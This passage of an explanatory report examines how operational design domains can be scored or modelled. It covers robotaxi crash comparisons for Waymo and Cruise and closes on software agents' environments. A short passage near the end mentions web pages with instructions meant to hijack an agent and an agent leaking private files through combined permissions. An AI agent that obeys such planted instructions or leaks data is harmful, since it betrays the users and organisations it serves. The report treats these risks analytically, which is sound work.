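
Planners also mark parts of the route where the system may not navigate, including shallow waters and areas where they expect bad weather. These areas create scheduled exits, and the officer has to take over when such an area is at most 12 minutes away.

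Ugé and Hochgeschurz had not yet set default limits for five of the 15 factors, including traffic density and the ship's speed. They also want the ship's master to be able to adjust the limits for factors such as wind speed and visibility, because what is critical depends on the ship and its crew. The same software could therefore have a different ODD on each ship, and its developer would no longer set that ODD alone.

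## Can an operational design domain be turned into a measure?

An ODD on its own specifies only whether a condition is permitted. Getting a number from it requires additional information about the world, the system or both. Osborne and Hawkins make a similar point about safety analysis in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. In their example, a shuttle carries passengers between an airport terminal and its car parks, and an analyst wants to know how dangerous it would be if the front lidar (a laser sensor) failed. A list of operating conditions isn't enough to determine this, because the danger also depends on what the shuttle can do by itself and which manoeuvres bring it close to other vehicles and people.

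Researchers have tried to turn an operational design domain into a measure by adding weights, probabilities or a record of the system's training. Weights produce a score that describes only the environment. Probabilities also describe the environment, but a developer can combine them with the system's failure rates to measure how well the system matches it. A record of training gives a less direct estimate of that match.

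### A weighted score

Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, forecasts when various kinds of driverless vehicle will be in general use. One input is an *ODD complexity factor*:

γ = 0.3 × weather + 0.25 × traffic density + 0.25 × road complexity + 0.2 × speed range.

Each condition has a score from 0 to 1. For weather, an ODD that allows only fair weather scores 0.2, and one that allows all weather scores 1. For speed, an ODD that allows only low speeds scores 0.2, and one that allows 0 to 80 miles per hour scores 1. If somebody gave the hospital shuttle scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, its γ would be 0.355.

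The weights add up to 1 and no score is above 1, so γ can't be above 1. But Perrone also suggests that 1 might be a baseline, with higher values for places more complex than the baseline, such as a chaotic city. Dividing every γ by that of a chosen baseline ODD would allow values above 1, but he doesn't do this.

He also does not calculate the values he uses in his forecasts. He assigns 1 to private cars, 0.9 to robotaxis, 0.5 to delivery vans and shuttles, 0.4 to motorway lorries, 0.3 to military vehicles and 0.2 to vehicles in mines and on industrial sites. The value for lorries seems too low under his formula. If they have to drive in all weather at up to 80 miles per hour, weather and speed alone contribute 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

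Perrone multiplies the required test distance by γ, which is harder to justify than the score itself. For a final test without failures, he starts from 844 million miles, the distance that would demonstrate a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles with 95% confidence and a safety factor of 2. For a mine, γ is 0.2, which reduces the distance to 169 million miles. A simple site may make a low failure rate easier to achieve, but the distance needed to demonstrate that rate still depends on the rate and the confidence level, however simple the site is. After 169 million miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 18 per billion miles, 2.5 times the target.

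He then multiplies by a second factor, δ, for the share of possible conditions that the ODD includes. This counts some restrictions twice. For example, limiting a car to fair weather lowers γ from 1 to 0.76. If it also reduces δ to 0.3, the required distance falls to 23% of the original.

Perrone describes his values as rough and calls for validated methods of assigning γ. If a developer widens an ODD and no score falls, γ can't fall, so the formula agrees with the ranking by containment. It also ranks ODDs that containment leaves unranked, but only by relying on weights that Perrone hasn't tested against failures. Because the formula adds the scores, snow contributes the same amount to γ on a flat road as on a steep, cobbled one.

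### A probability model

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, estimates how often conditions occur instead of scoring how complex they are. To show why frequency matters, he uses the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there should be 90.7%. Pairwise testing has the same problem because it selects conditions for coverage and not for how often they occur, so its pass rate doesn't estimate the success rate in use.

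His solution is a *probabilistically extended ontology*, or PEON, an idea that Wiesbrock and Grossmann (2024) outlined in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. An ontology here is a structured description of the things in an ODD, their attributes and their relationships. Wiesbrock's main example is an automatic train, and he builds the model in five steps:

1. List the things that the train may encounter and their attributes, such as signals and their positions.
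2. Divide each attribute into classes, such as snow, rain and no rain. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case.
3. Find the overall frequency of each class, for example from weather records, ignoring the other attributes for now.
4. Describe how the attributes depend on one another. For example, it doesn't snow in warm weather, and midday is usually warmer than night.
5. Use an algorithm to calculate probabilities for the combinations that fit both the frequencies and the dependencies.

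Suppose that 20% of hours are cold, 80% are warm, and it snows in 5% of all hours. If snow and temperature were independent, 4% of all hours would be both warm and snowy. The rule against warm snow excludes these hours. To keep the total at 5%, the algorithm has to put all the snow into the cold hours, so it snows in a quarter of them.

For a looser dependency, the modeller draws a curve F(t) for the expected temperature at time t. Among all the joint probabilities p(T, t) with the right overall frequencies, the algorithm finds those that minimise the average distance from the curve:

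Σ |T − F(t)| × p(T, t).

Real weather doesn't follow a curve this closely, so the modeller can add noise. A class d steps from the expected one then gets a weight of exp(−βd²), which the algorithm rescales to preserve the frequencies.

This method saves a lot of work, because nobody has to enter a probability for every combination. But the probabilities of unusual combinations can then depend on the value assumed for β. For a class three steps from the expected one, the weight before rescaling is about 0.0001 if β is 1 and 0.41 if β is 0.1. Fog under a high sun might therefore be extremely rare or fairly common in the model. Wiesbrock points out that modellers can check such parameters against data, although there may be little data for rare combinations.

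To generate a test, a program selects an abstract case at random using the calculated probabilities, then chooses exact values within that case's classes. If "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, for example, one test might use 87 km/h. A simulator can then turn the case into images.

As with crash rates, estimating the failure probability to within 20% takes about 96 failures. If about 1 test in 1,000 fails, that takes about 96,000 tests, and if snow occurs 1% of the time, only 960 of them would include it. A tester can include snow more often than it occurs and correct for this by importance sampling. Wiesbrock describes a similar correction for existing test results, but it works only if those tests include every combination of conditions that matters in the ODD.

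Deciding how finely to divide the conditions is difficult. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing them until the system is equally likely to fail throughout each class, though he admits that this can hardly be done systematically. The rule also makes the model partly extrinsic, because a train with radar may need fewer classes of fog than one that relies on cameras. Osborne and Hawkins recommend starting with broad categories and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows that it matters. For instance, "moisture" may be enough until the designers know whether a wet floor or a wet camera lens would endanger their robot.

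Any gaps in the ODD also carry over to the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires a well-defined and validated ODD for setting performance requirements for learned components, because the data have to come from that ODD.

Wiesbrock shows that such a model can be built, but not yet that it predicts failures. His demonstration includes tracks of three to seven sections, signals, weather, a station, a wood, and two roads with cars that cross the line. Many of its frequencies are equal, and the cars don't slow down before the crossing. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary version to generate prototype tests for a railway object detector. Wiesbrock also cites earlier experiments on a simple example, in which even rough probability models did significantly better than combinatorial selection. He leaves an in-depth trial and a comparison with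 conventional methods as the next step.

### The cost of lifting a no-snow rule

With a probability for each condition, a developer can calculate the overall failure rate:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of trips in condition i) × (failure rate in condition i).

Here is an invented taxi service that operates in all weather:

| Condition | Share of trips | Failure rate per trip | Failures in a million trips | Share of failures |
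|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Rain | 9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Snow | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 85% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.8 | |

Snow causes about 85% of the failures. If the ODD excluded it, the other 990,000 trips would produce 1.8 failures, or 1.82 per million trips. Allowing snow therefore adds only about 1% more trips but makes the failure rate about 6.5 times as high. Perrone's factor γ would rise by only 0.12 if allowing snow raised the weather score from 0.6 to 1.

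This calculation measures the match between the system and the world, so its result, like an intervention rate, changes with the mix of trips even if the ODD and the system stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) therefore represents each place where a vehicle operates as a probability distribution over scenarios, not just as a set of scenarios.

An acceptable overall error rate can also hide an unacceptable rate for one group. In an example from Wiesbrock, a train has to detect people on the track and may miss at most 1 in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin but 1 in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock proposes requiring the same standard for each group and drawing separate tests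 for each from the model. A developer could likewise require the same standard in snow as in other conditions and test it separately.

### Which inputs are unknown?

The easiest inputs to find for the taxi calculation are the shares of trips in each type of weather. Weather records give a first estimate, but they count hours rather than trips, and people may take more taxis in the rain and stay at home in the snow. The failure rate in dry weather takes longer to establish, because showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in a million requires about 3 million dry trips without a failure.

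The failure rate in snow is usually unknown when the developer needs it most, because the no-snow rule prevents the trips that would reveal it. The result depends heavily on this number:

| Failure rate in snow | Failures per million trips | Share caused by snow | Increase when the rule is lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 36% | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.8 | 85% | 6.5 times |
| 1 in 100 | 101.8 | 98% | 56 times |

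By contrast, doubling the failure rate in dry weather would add only 0.9 failures per million trips.

The developer can instead start from an acceptable overall failure rate and work out the rate the system must achieve in snow. If the limit is 2 failures per million trips, dry weather and rain already account for 1.8, which leaves 0.2 for the 10,000 snowy trips. The failure rate in snow must therefore be at most 1 in 50,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 failure-free trips in snow, which would take about 15 million trips of ordinary service to accumulate. Simulation and track tests can reduce the number of road trips needed if failures there are representative of failures on the road.

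Real services have too little data even to rely on separate crash rates for whole cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses 648 Waymo crashes and 116 million miles from four US metropolitan areas to estimate insurance risk. In the standard form of this method, the estimate for a city is

Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the rate for all cities together,

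where the *credibility weight* Z is higher for a city with more data. The weights came out between 0.12 and 0.46, so each city's own record counted for less than half. Dividing the crashes by weather as well would make the weights lower still. The study also tries to learn how similar the cities' ODDs are, so that each estimate draws more on similar places. This is a promising use of ODDs, but according to its calculations, the benefit would become detectable only with about twelve cities.

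*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* treats the failure probabilities in both the old and the new surroundings as unknown. An assessor states how confident they are that each probability is below some small limit, then updates that confidence using the failure-free scenarios observed in each of the surroundings. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but when the taxi service has made no trips in snow, the assessor still has to base the initial confidence on something else.

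### Competence within the domain

One possible source is the system's training data. A system trained on many similar situations is more likely to cope than one trained on none, especially if the situation is simple. Braat and colleagues tested a competence score based on this idea on a planner trained in Singapore and driven through recorded scenes from Boston. Their coverage measure adapts an earlier measure of how much of an ODD a set of recorded scenarios covers.

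They turn each moment of driving into a graph, a network that links the car to the lanes, crossings and road users around it. A program then searches the graph for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection, entering a roundabout or following another vehicle. Several patterns can occur together. If the same combination occurs c times in the training data, its coverage is

coverage = min(n, c)/n,

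where n is the number of occurrences that counts as enough. Braat and colleagues set n to the average count for all combinations. If n is 2,000 and a combination occurs 500 times, its coverage is 0.25. With a complexity of 0.2, the planner's competence is 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2.

The coverage figures show what the planner has had little chance to learn. Straight roads appear in 116,838 of the 179,144 scenes in the Singapore data, but the three roundabout patterns occur only 508 times in all. Another 5,457 scenes, such as those in car parks, match none of the nine patterns.

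The full score, which was only weakly related to the planner's errors, does worst where a warning would be most valuable. The *miss rate*, the share of predicted paths that end more than two metres from the recorded one, should fall as competence rises, but it increases from the lowest band of competence (0 to 0.2) to the middle one (0.4 to 0.6). Braat and colleagues point out that a planner can still be right in an unfamiliar scene. In one example, it correctly predicts that the car will stay stationary behind the vehicle ahead.

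The formula also limits the competence score that training can achieve. Coverage stops at 1 after n occurrences, so competence can never be higher than 1 minus the complexity. In a scene with a complexity of 0.5, a planner trained on a million examples scores no higher than one trained on 2,000. Braat and colleagues recognise the extreme case, where a complexity of 1 always gives a competence of 0, and plan to change the formula. They intend complex scenes to need more coverage, and letting n increase with complexity would be closer to that intention.

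A competence of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success. To turn competence into a failure rate, a developer would have to measure how often the system fails at each level of competence, then check that the relationship holds in new surroundings. Competence couldn't yet supply the missing rate for snow, though, because the graphs don't include the weather. A planner trained in Singapore would get the same score for a Boston street in a snowstorm as for the same scene in sunshine.

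## What has happened as driverless vehicles were given wider domains?

Robotaxis are the best-documented case of a developer removing constraints in stages. Waymo's record is the fullest because the company publishes both its cars' mileage and their crashes. Its cars have had about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers since the early years of the service, while the domain grew from one suburb to large parts of five metropolitan areas. This is strong evidence that the cars cope with the streets they use, but much weaker evidence about how their performance changes with complexity, because the software, vehicles and streets all changed together.

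### How Waymo's domain grew

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, first opened its driverless cars to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a US research body funded by insurers.

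Driverless fleets also expanded in smaller steps within metropolitan areas. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by Waymo employees, reports that the first driverless fleet in Arizona covered 909,000 miles, all in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler. Its replacement also drives in downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale. In San Francisco, most of the first 100,000 driverless miles were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood where human drivers crash less than elsewhere in the city. The north-east of the city was added last and soon accounted for a large share of the miles.

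By June 2024, the cars could use nearly all surface streets in their service areas with speed limits up to 50 miles per hour, but not in fog, rain or blowing sand above certain thresholds. Waymo opened motorways to passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had joined up its Bay Area service and expanded into airports.

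Waymo removed the human driver early, in a quiet suburb, then allowed its vehicles into denser areas and finally allowed higher speeds. There is little published data on driving in snow, because none of the five areas in Waymo's crash comparison gets much of it.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

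| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count and the human rate as exact. Treating the human rate as exact makes little difference because human drivers cover so many more miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison.

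These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human crash rate. The human rate for injury crashes is adjusted upward to include those not reported to police, an estimated 32% nationally. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports that NHTSA requires from every operator, and it lets anyone download the data. IIHS independently studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

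Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years, and the IIHS study includes crashes without injuries, which are much harder to count consistently. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain the IIHS study's low figure for San Francisco. Chen and colleagues note that some Californian agencies record only a portion of crashes without injuries, or none, which would make human drivers look safer than they are.

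Neither set of city figures isolates the effect of removing a particular constraint. Waymo also divides its results into 11 types of crash, but not by weather, and it leaves out motorways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. The main results therefore don't show the effects of high speed and snow, the two changes that would reveal most about a wider domain. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) provides human crash rates for motorways so that researchers can later compare driverless cars with human drivers there.

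### Dynamic benchmarks

A robotaxi service that moves from a suburb to a city centre should be compared with human drivers in the city centre. Chen and colleagues do this with a *dynamic benchmark*, the crash rate human drivers would have if they drove in the same places as the robotaxis, in the same proportions:

dynamic benchmark = Σ (Waymo's miles in area s × human crash rate in area s) ÷ Waymo's total miles.

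This is the same weighted average as the overall failure rate of the invented taxi service in snow, but for human drivers' failures. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 in the centre. If they drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs, their average is 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that drives 75% of its miles in the centre has a benchmark of 6.5. If the fleet has 3.2 crashes per million miles, it matches the ordinary human average but is 51% below the dynamic benchmark.

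Chen and colleagues divided three counties into squares of about 1.27 square kilometres and used 21.9 million Waymo miles to weight them. The *multiplier* is the dynamic benchmark divided by the ordinary county average, so a value above 1 means that Waymo's cars drove in places where people crash more:

| Multiplier | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to police | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
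| Crashes with a reported injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

The multiplier also rose as the domain widened. In Phoenix it was 1.01 for the fleet confined to Chandler and 1.14 for the fleet that replaced it, so by this measure the newer fleet's surroundings were about 13% more difficult. In San Francisco the multiplier started below 1 and rose to 1.38 as the service spread to the north-east.

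The crash rate of robotaxis can rise even if their percentage reduction relative to human drivers stays the same. If Waymo's cars stay 80% below a human benchmark that rises by 38%, their own crash rate also rises by 38%. The percentage reduction is a reasonable way to judge whether robotaxis improve on human driving, but a developer who wants to know how often the cars will crash in a new district also needs the absolute rate.

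Crash rates also depend on the time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusted for both place and time over 127 million Waymo miles. They found that human drivers with the same mix of miles would crash at 1.41 to 1.71 times their usual rate, depending on the outcome measured. Compared with this adjusted human rate, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 82% lower (95% interval 77% to 88%), and its rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 90% lower (78% to 100%).

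### Do Waymo's cars crash more where people do?

Dynamic benchmarks use human crashes as a proxy for the difficulty of the environment. If the proxy worked well for robotaxis, they should crash more often in the cities where human drivers do. Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles allow a rough check:

| City | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
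| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |

The human rate is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's is only 1.2 times as high. Waymo's highest rate is in Los Angeles, which ranks fourth for human drivers. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.1, so a city's human crash rate is almost no help in predicting Waymo's rate there.

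Five cities are too few to settle the question, and Atlanta's figure is based on about seven Waymo crashes. Human crash reporting may also differ between cities. Still, the weak relationship suggests that the high percentage in San Francisco comes mostly from the high human rate there, not from unusually good driving by Waymo's cars.

The types of crash differ too. Human drivers covering Waymo's miles would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the expected human injury crashes but 48% of Waymo's. Another driver probably hit the Waymo car in most of these, since Streetsblog USA reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. A junction with poor visibility may therefore add much less to a robotaxi's risk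 than a road full of drivers who follow too closely.

### Where the proxy fails

Human crash rates depend on the driver as well as the road. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that between midnight and 4 am, people crash 2 to 5 times as often as average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times as often at weekends. It attributes this to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. A robotaxi doesn't get tired or drunk, although it still encounters drivers who are. Part of the extra difficulty of driving at night is therefore extrinsic complexity that only human drivers face.

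In the 127-million-mile study, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and 189 of those avoided crashes were between 8 pm and 4 am. If many of the human crashes at night happened because people had been drinking, the difference is weaker evidence that the cars can handle difficult streets, though the benefit to the public is the same. Comparing the cars with sober, attentive drivers would separate the cars' ability from the effect of human drinking, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

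Using human crash rates as a proxy for difficulty leads to the opposite error on motorways. Across the 50 most populous US urban areas, the rate of fatal crashes among human drivers is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on motorways, so the proxy would class motorways as the easier environment. Yet Waymo did not open motorways to passengers until five years after its first surface streets. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 miles per hour needs nearly seven times the distance it needs at 25, and stopping in a lane when something is unclear is far more dangerous on a motorway. Commercial reasons may also have influenced the order in which Waymo opened them.

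The proxy is often unavailable for weather. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for severe weather because no data exist on how many miles people drive in it. Even with such data, the crash rate would depend on people's driving habits. For example, if careful drivers stay home when it snows, the crash rate in snow covers only the people who still drive.

Human crashes are also a poor guide to which situations are hard for driverless vehicles, because people handle some of those situations without thinking. If drivers almost never crash because of a police officer's hand signals, a benchmark based on human crashes gives hand signals almost no weight, no matter how often a robotaxi misinterprets them.

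### Failures inside the domain

A robotaxi can also fail badly without crashing. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. School buses are common in Waymo's domain, and the law on passing them is clear. A car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, so most of these failures don't raise the crash rate, but they matter because a child occasionally runs into the road.

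That month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The outage produced so many requests at once that the answers were delayed.

All the cars share the same remote staff, so a widespread outage can cause delays that a single broken light would not. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If isolated faults produce one request a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If an outage produces 50, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting. An ODD that lists dark signals as a permitted condition does not specify how many may be dark at the same time. Tests of one car at one junction would not reveal the problem, because it depends on how many cars across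 the city need help at once.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because human crash data normally leave out untouched vehicles too. If a driver swerves around a stationary robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash may therefore be missing from Waymo's total. Leaving out these crashes keeps the comparison consistent, but a measure of coping capacity should also include blocked junctions, illegal manoeuvres and crashes that the system helped to cause.

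### Cruise's different order

Cruise, a competitor controlled by General Motors, started in a dense city. In 2022 it opened a driverless service in San Francisco, but only late at night, in part of the city and at speeds up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo had limited its first public service mainly by place, while Cruise also limited hours and speed.

Starting at night made sense for Cruise if traffic was the main difficulty, because the streets are emptier then. Human crash rates, however, were a reason to start during the day. According to Chen and colleagues, the rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco in 2016 was 25% above average between 6:30 pm and 3 am and 31% above it between 3 am and 6 am, but below average during the day. The two companies' first domains show that developers can release systems without agreeing on which environment is simplest.

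Cruise's expansion ended after a crash in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Pulling over is a typical minimal risk manoeuvre, but here it made the outcome worse because the car had misjudged the collision.

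The evidence doesn't show whether Cruise failed because it removed constraints in the wrong order. Waymo and Cruise also differed in software, sensors, vehicles and management, and one crash can't separate these causes. IIHS classed 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles as reportable to the police, but couldn't calculate a rate because it had no mileage for the vehicles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars within San Francisco. A comparison in one city can show which fleet crashed less there, but not whether starting in a suburb was the reason.

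### What changed besides the domain

Waymo says its safety performance has been consistent while its operating environment "changed substantially", and the totals support this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks. Waymo's figure was 82% at the end of 2025, after about 171 million miles, and still 82% in June 2026.

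Cumulative totals respond slowly to recent changes, so subtracting one edition from the next gives a better picture of recent performance. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the number of avoided injury crashes rose from 544 to 841. Together with the percentages, this implies about 64 injury crashes in the latest 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 361, again a reduction of about 82%. This calculation is approximate because Waymo rounds its percentages and can revise its benchmarks, but it shows no sign that safety has recently declined.

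The overall injury crash rate could still hide a problem on newly opened streets. If those streets accounted for a tenth of the latest miles and had twice the usual injury crash rate, the overall rate would rise by only 10%. With 64 crashes, chance alone could easily move it by 20% in either direction.

Better software could also conceal the effect of a harder domain. Suppose the same software would crash twice as often in a new district as in the original one. If an update halves the crash rate everywhere, the new district's rate will equal the original district's old rate, and the company's record will appear unchanged. Waymo combines data from different software versions in most of its research because separating the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group.

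In Phoenix, Waymo operated the Chrysler Pacifica without a driver only in Chandler, but it operated the Jaguar I-PACE driverless across a much wider area. A simple comparison of the two fleets therefore can't separate the effect of the wider domain from the effect of the new car. Waymo also chooses when to expand, presumably when it expects the cars to do well, so the record contains few of the expansions that would have gone badly.

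A fairer test would compare old and new districts in the same months, when the cars run similar software. Waymo publishes its miles by small area and the dates of its crashes, so outsiders could work out the miles driven in each period by subtracting one edition of the data from the next. There would be few crashes to compare, but a software update that improved driving everywhere could not hide a higher crash rate in the new districts.

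## Do these measures carry over to software agents?

The response curve carries over well to software agents, and the best-known measure of what they can do comes from fitting such a curve. Environmental complexity carries over less well, because the frameworks for assessing an agent's environment give no scale for its complexity. An ODD can list the tools an agent is allowed to use, but not the messages and web pages it might have to read.

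### What limits a software agent's environment?

The agents here are language models with access to tools. The model reads a task, uses a tool, reads the result and continues this way until it stops or reaches a limit. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), the tools can include command lines, interfaces to other programs and other agents, and the agent decides which to use and when. The paper distinguishes domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones by the range of tasks they support. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

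Six constraints do for these agents roughly what fences and speed caps do for vehicles:

| Constraint | Fixed test | Sandbox | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | None | Command line, file editor | Also a browser, email and payments |
| Network access | None | None, or a few listed sites | Any site |
| Data | Supplied with the question | Copies of files | Live records and strangers' web pages |
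| Other users | None | None, or simulated ones | People and other agents |
| Duration | One answer | Minutes to hours | Days or longer |
| Undoing actions | Nothing to undo | Restart from a saved copy | Often impossible |

These constraints interact. An agent can leak a company's private files only if it can both read them and reach the network, so a developer who tests each permission separately will miss this danger.

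Whether an agent can undo its actions often matters more than how many it takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which the agent made only two external changes, renaming an account and messaging the wrong person. Suppose an agent gets each action right 99% of the time. Its chance of getting all 98 right is 0.99⁹⁸, or about 37%. But if it can notice and repair every mistake except those in the two external changes, its chance of success is 0.99², or about 98%.

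The duration of a run also depends partly on the agent. According to the same paper, repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A weaker agent therefore spends longer in its environment, which gives other users and outside events more time to change it.

### From a fixed test to the open internet

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the non-profit evaluator METR, includes a test in which the model has to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. The test has four possible answers, or 2 bits, and nothing the model does can change the question.

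In a sandbox, the agent's own actions create new situations. If it has 20 sensible commands to choose from at each of 30 steps, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible sequences. But the developer chose every file and program in the sandbox and can restart it from a saved copy. Testers can therefore repeat a test almost exactly, which they can't do on a road.

The open internet has no such list of contents. Pages change during a run, other people act on the same records, and an account the agent creates on Monday will still be there on Tuesday. Counting the possible texts doesn't help much either. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word pages, but almost all of them are nonsense that no agent will ever see.

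Internet access also exposes the agent to text written by people with their own goals. A web page with instructions to run a command may be a genuine manual or an attempt to hijack the agent. But internet access makes some tasks easier, because the agent can look up the documentation for an unfamiliar program.

### The environment in frameworks for agency

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides "agenticness" into four components: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Under this definition, an environment is more complex if it spans several domains, involves several stakeholders, or requires the system to operate for a long time or use several external tools.

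They give no thresholds or weights for these features, so the list is a checklist, not a scale. In their one example, a system that plays every board game expertly has greater environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. The comparison works because the first system's environments include the second's, as with ODDs. It wouldn't work between an agent that books travel on five websites and one that maintains a single program for a month.

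The example also shows that their "environmental complexity" is closer to coping capacity. It is the complexity of the environments in which a system can achieve its goal, so a system that fails on the open internet gets no credit for operating there.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do offer levels. They describe agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and they treat the environment as part of efficacy, an agent's ability to perceive and affect its surroundings. A *simulated* environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a *mediated* environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. In a *physical* environment, it acts on material objects directly. An agent that can only observe has efficacy level E.0 in any environment, and one with constrained impact on a simulated environment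 has level E.1. The level rises by one for each step from simulated to mediated to physical, and by one for each step from constrained to intermediate to comprehensive impact, up to E.5 for comprehensive impact on a physical environment.

This scale measures potential impact rather than complexity. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is at E.1, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms. A Waymo car is at E.4. The same car in an empty yard would still be in a physical environment, so the category doesn't reflect the complexity added when the car moves onto public roads.

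The levels are also only ordinal, so E.4 is higher than E.2 but not twice as high. For agents that can do more than observe, moving from a simulated to a physical environment counts as much as moving from constrained to comprehensive impact, because each adds two levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these judgements as heuristics and say the weighting may need to change for particular uses.

Software agents fit the three categories poorly. An agent that deletes a company's customer records without asking anyone may do permanent damage, yet it neither acts through people nor handles a material object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with tools, at E.3. They say it acts mainly in a mediated environment but can also affect the world more directly through calls to other programs. Many current agents act mainly through such calls.

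### Time horizons

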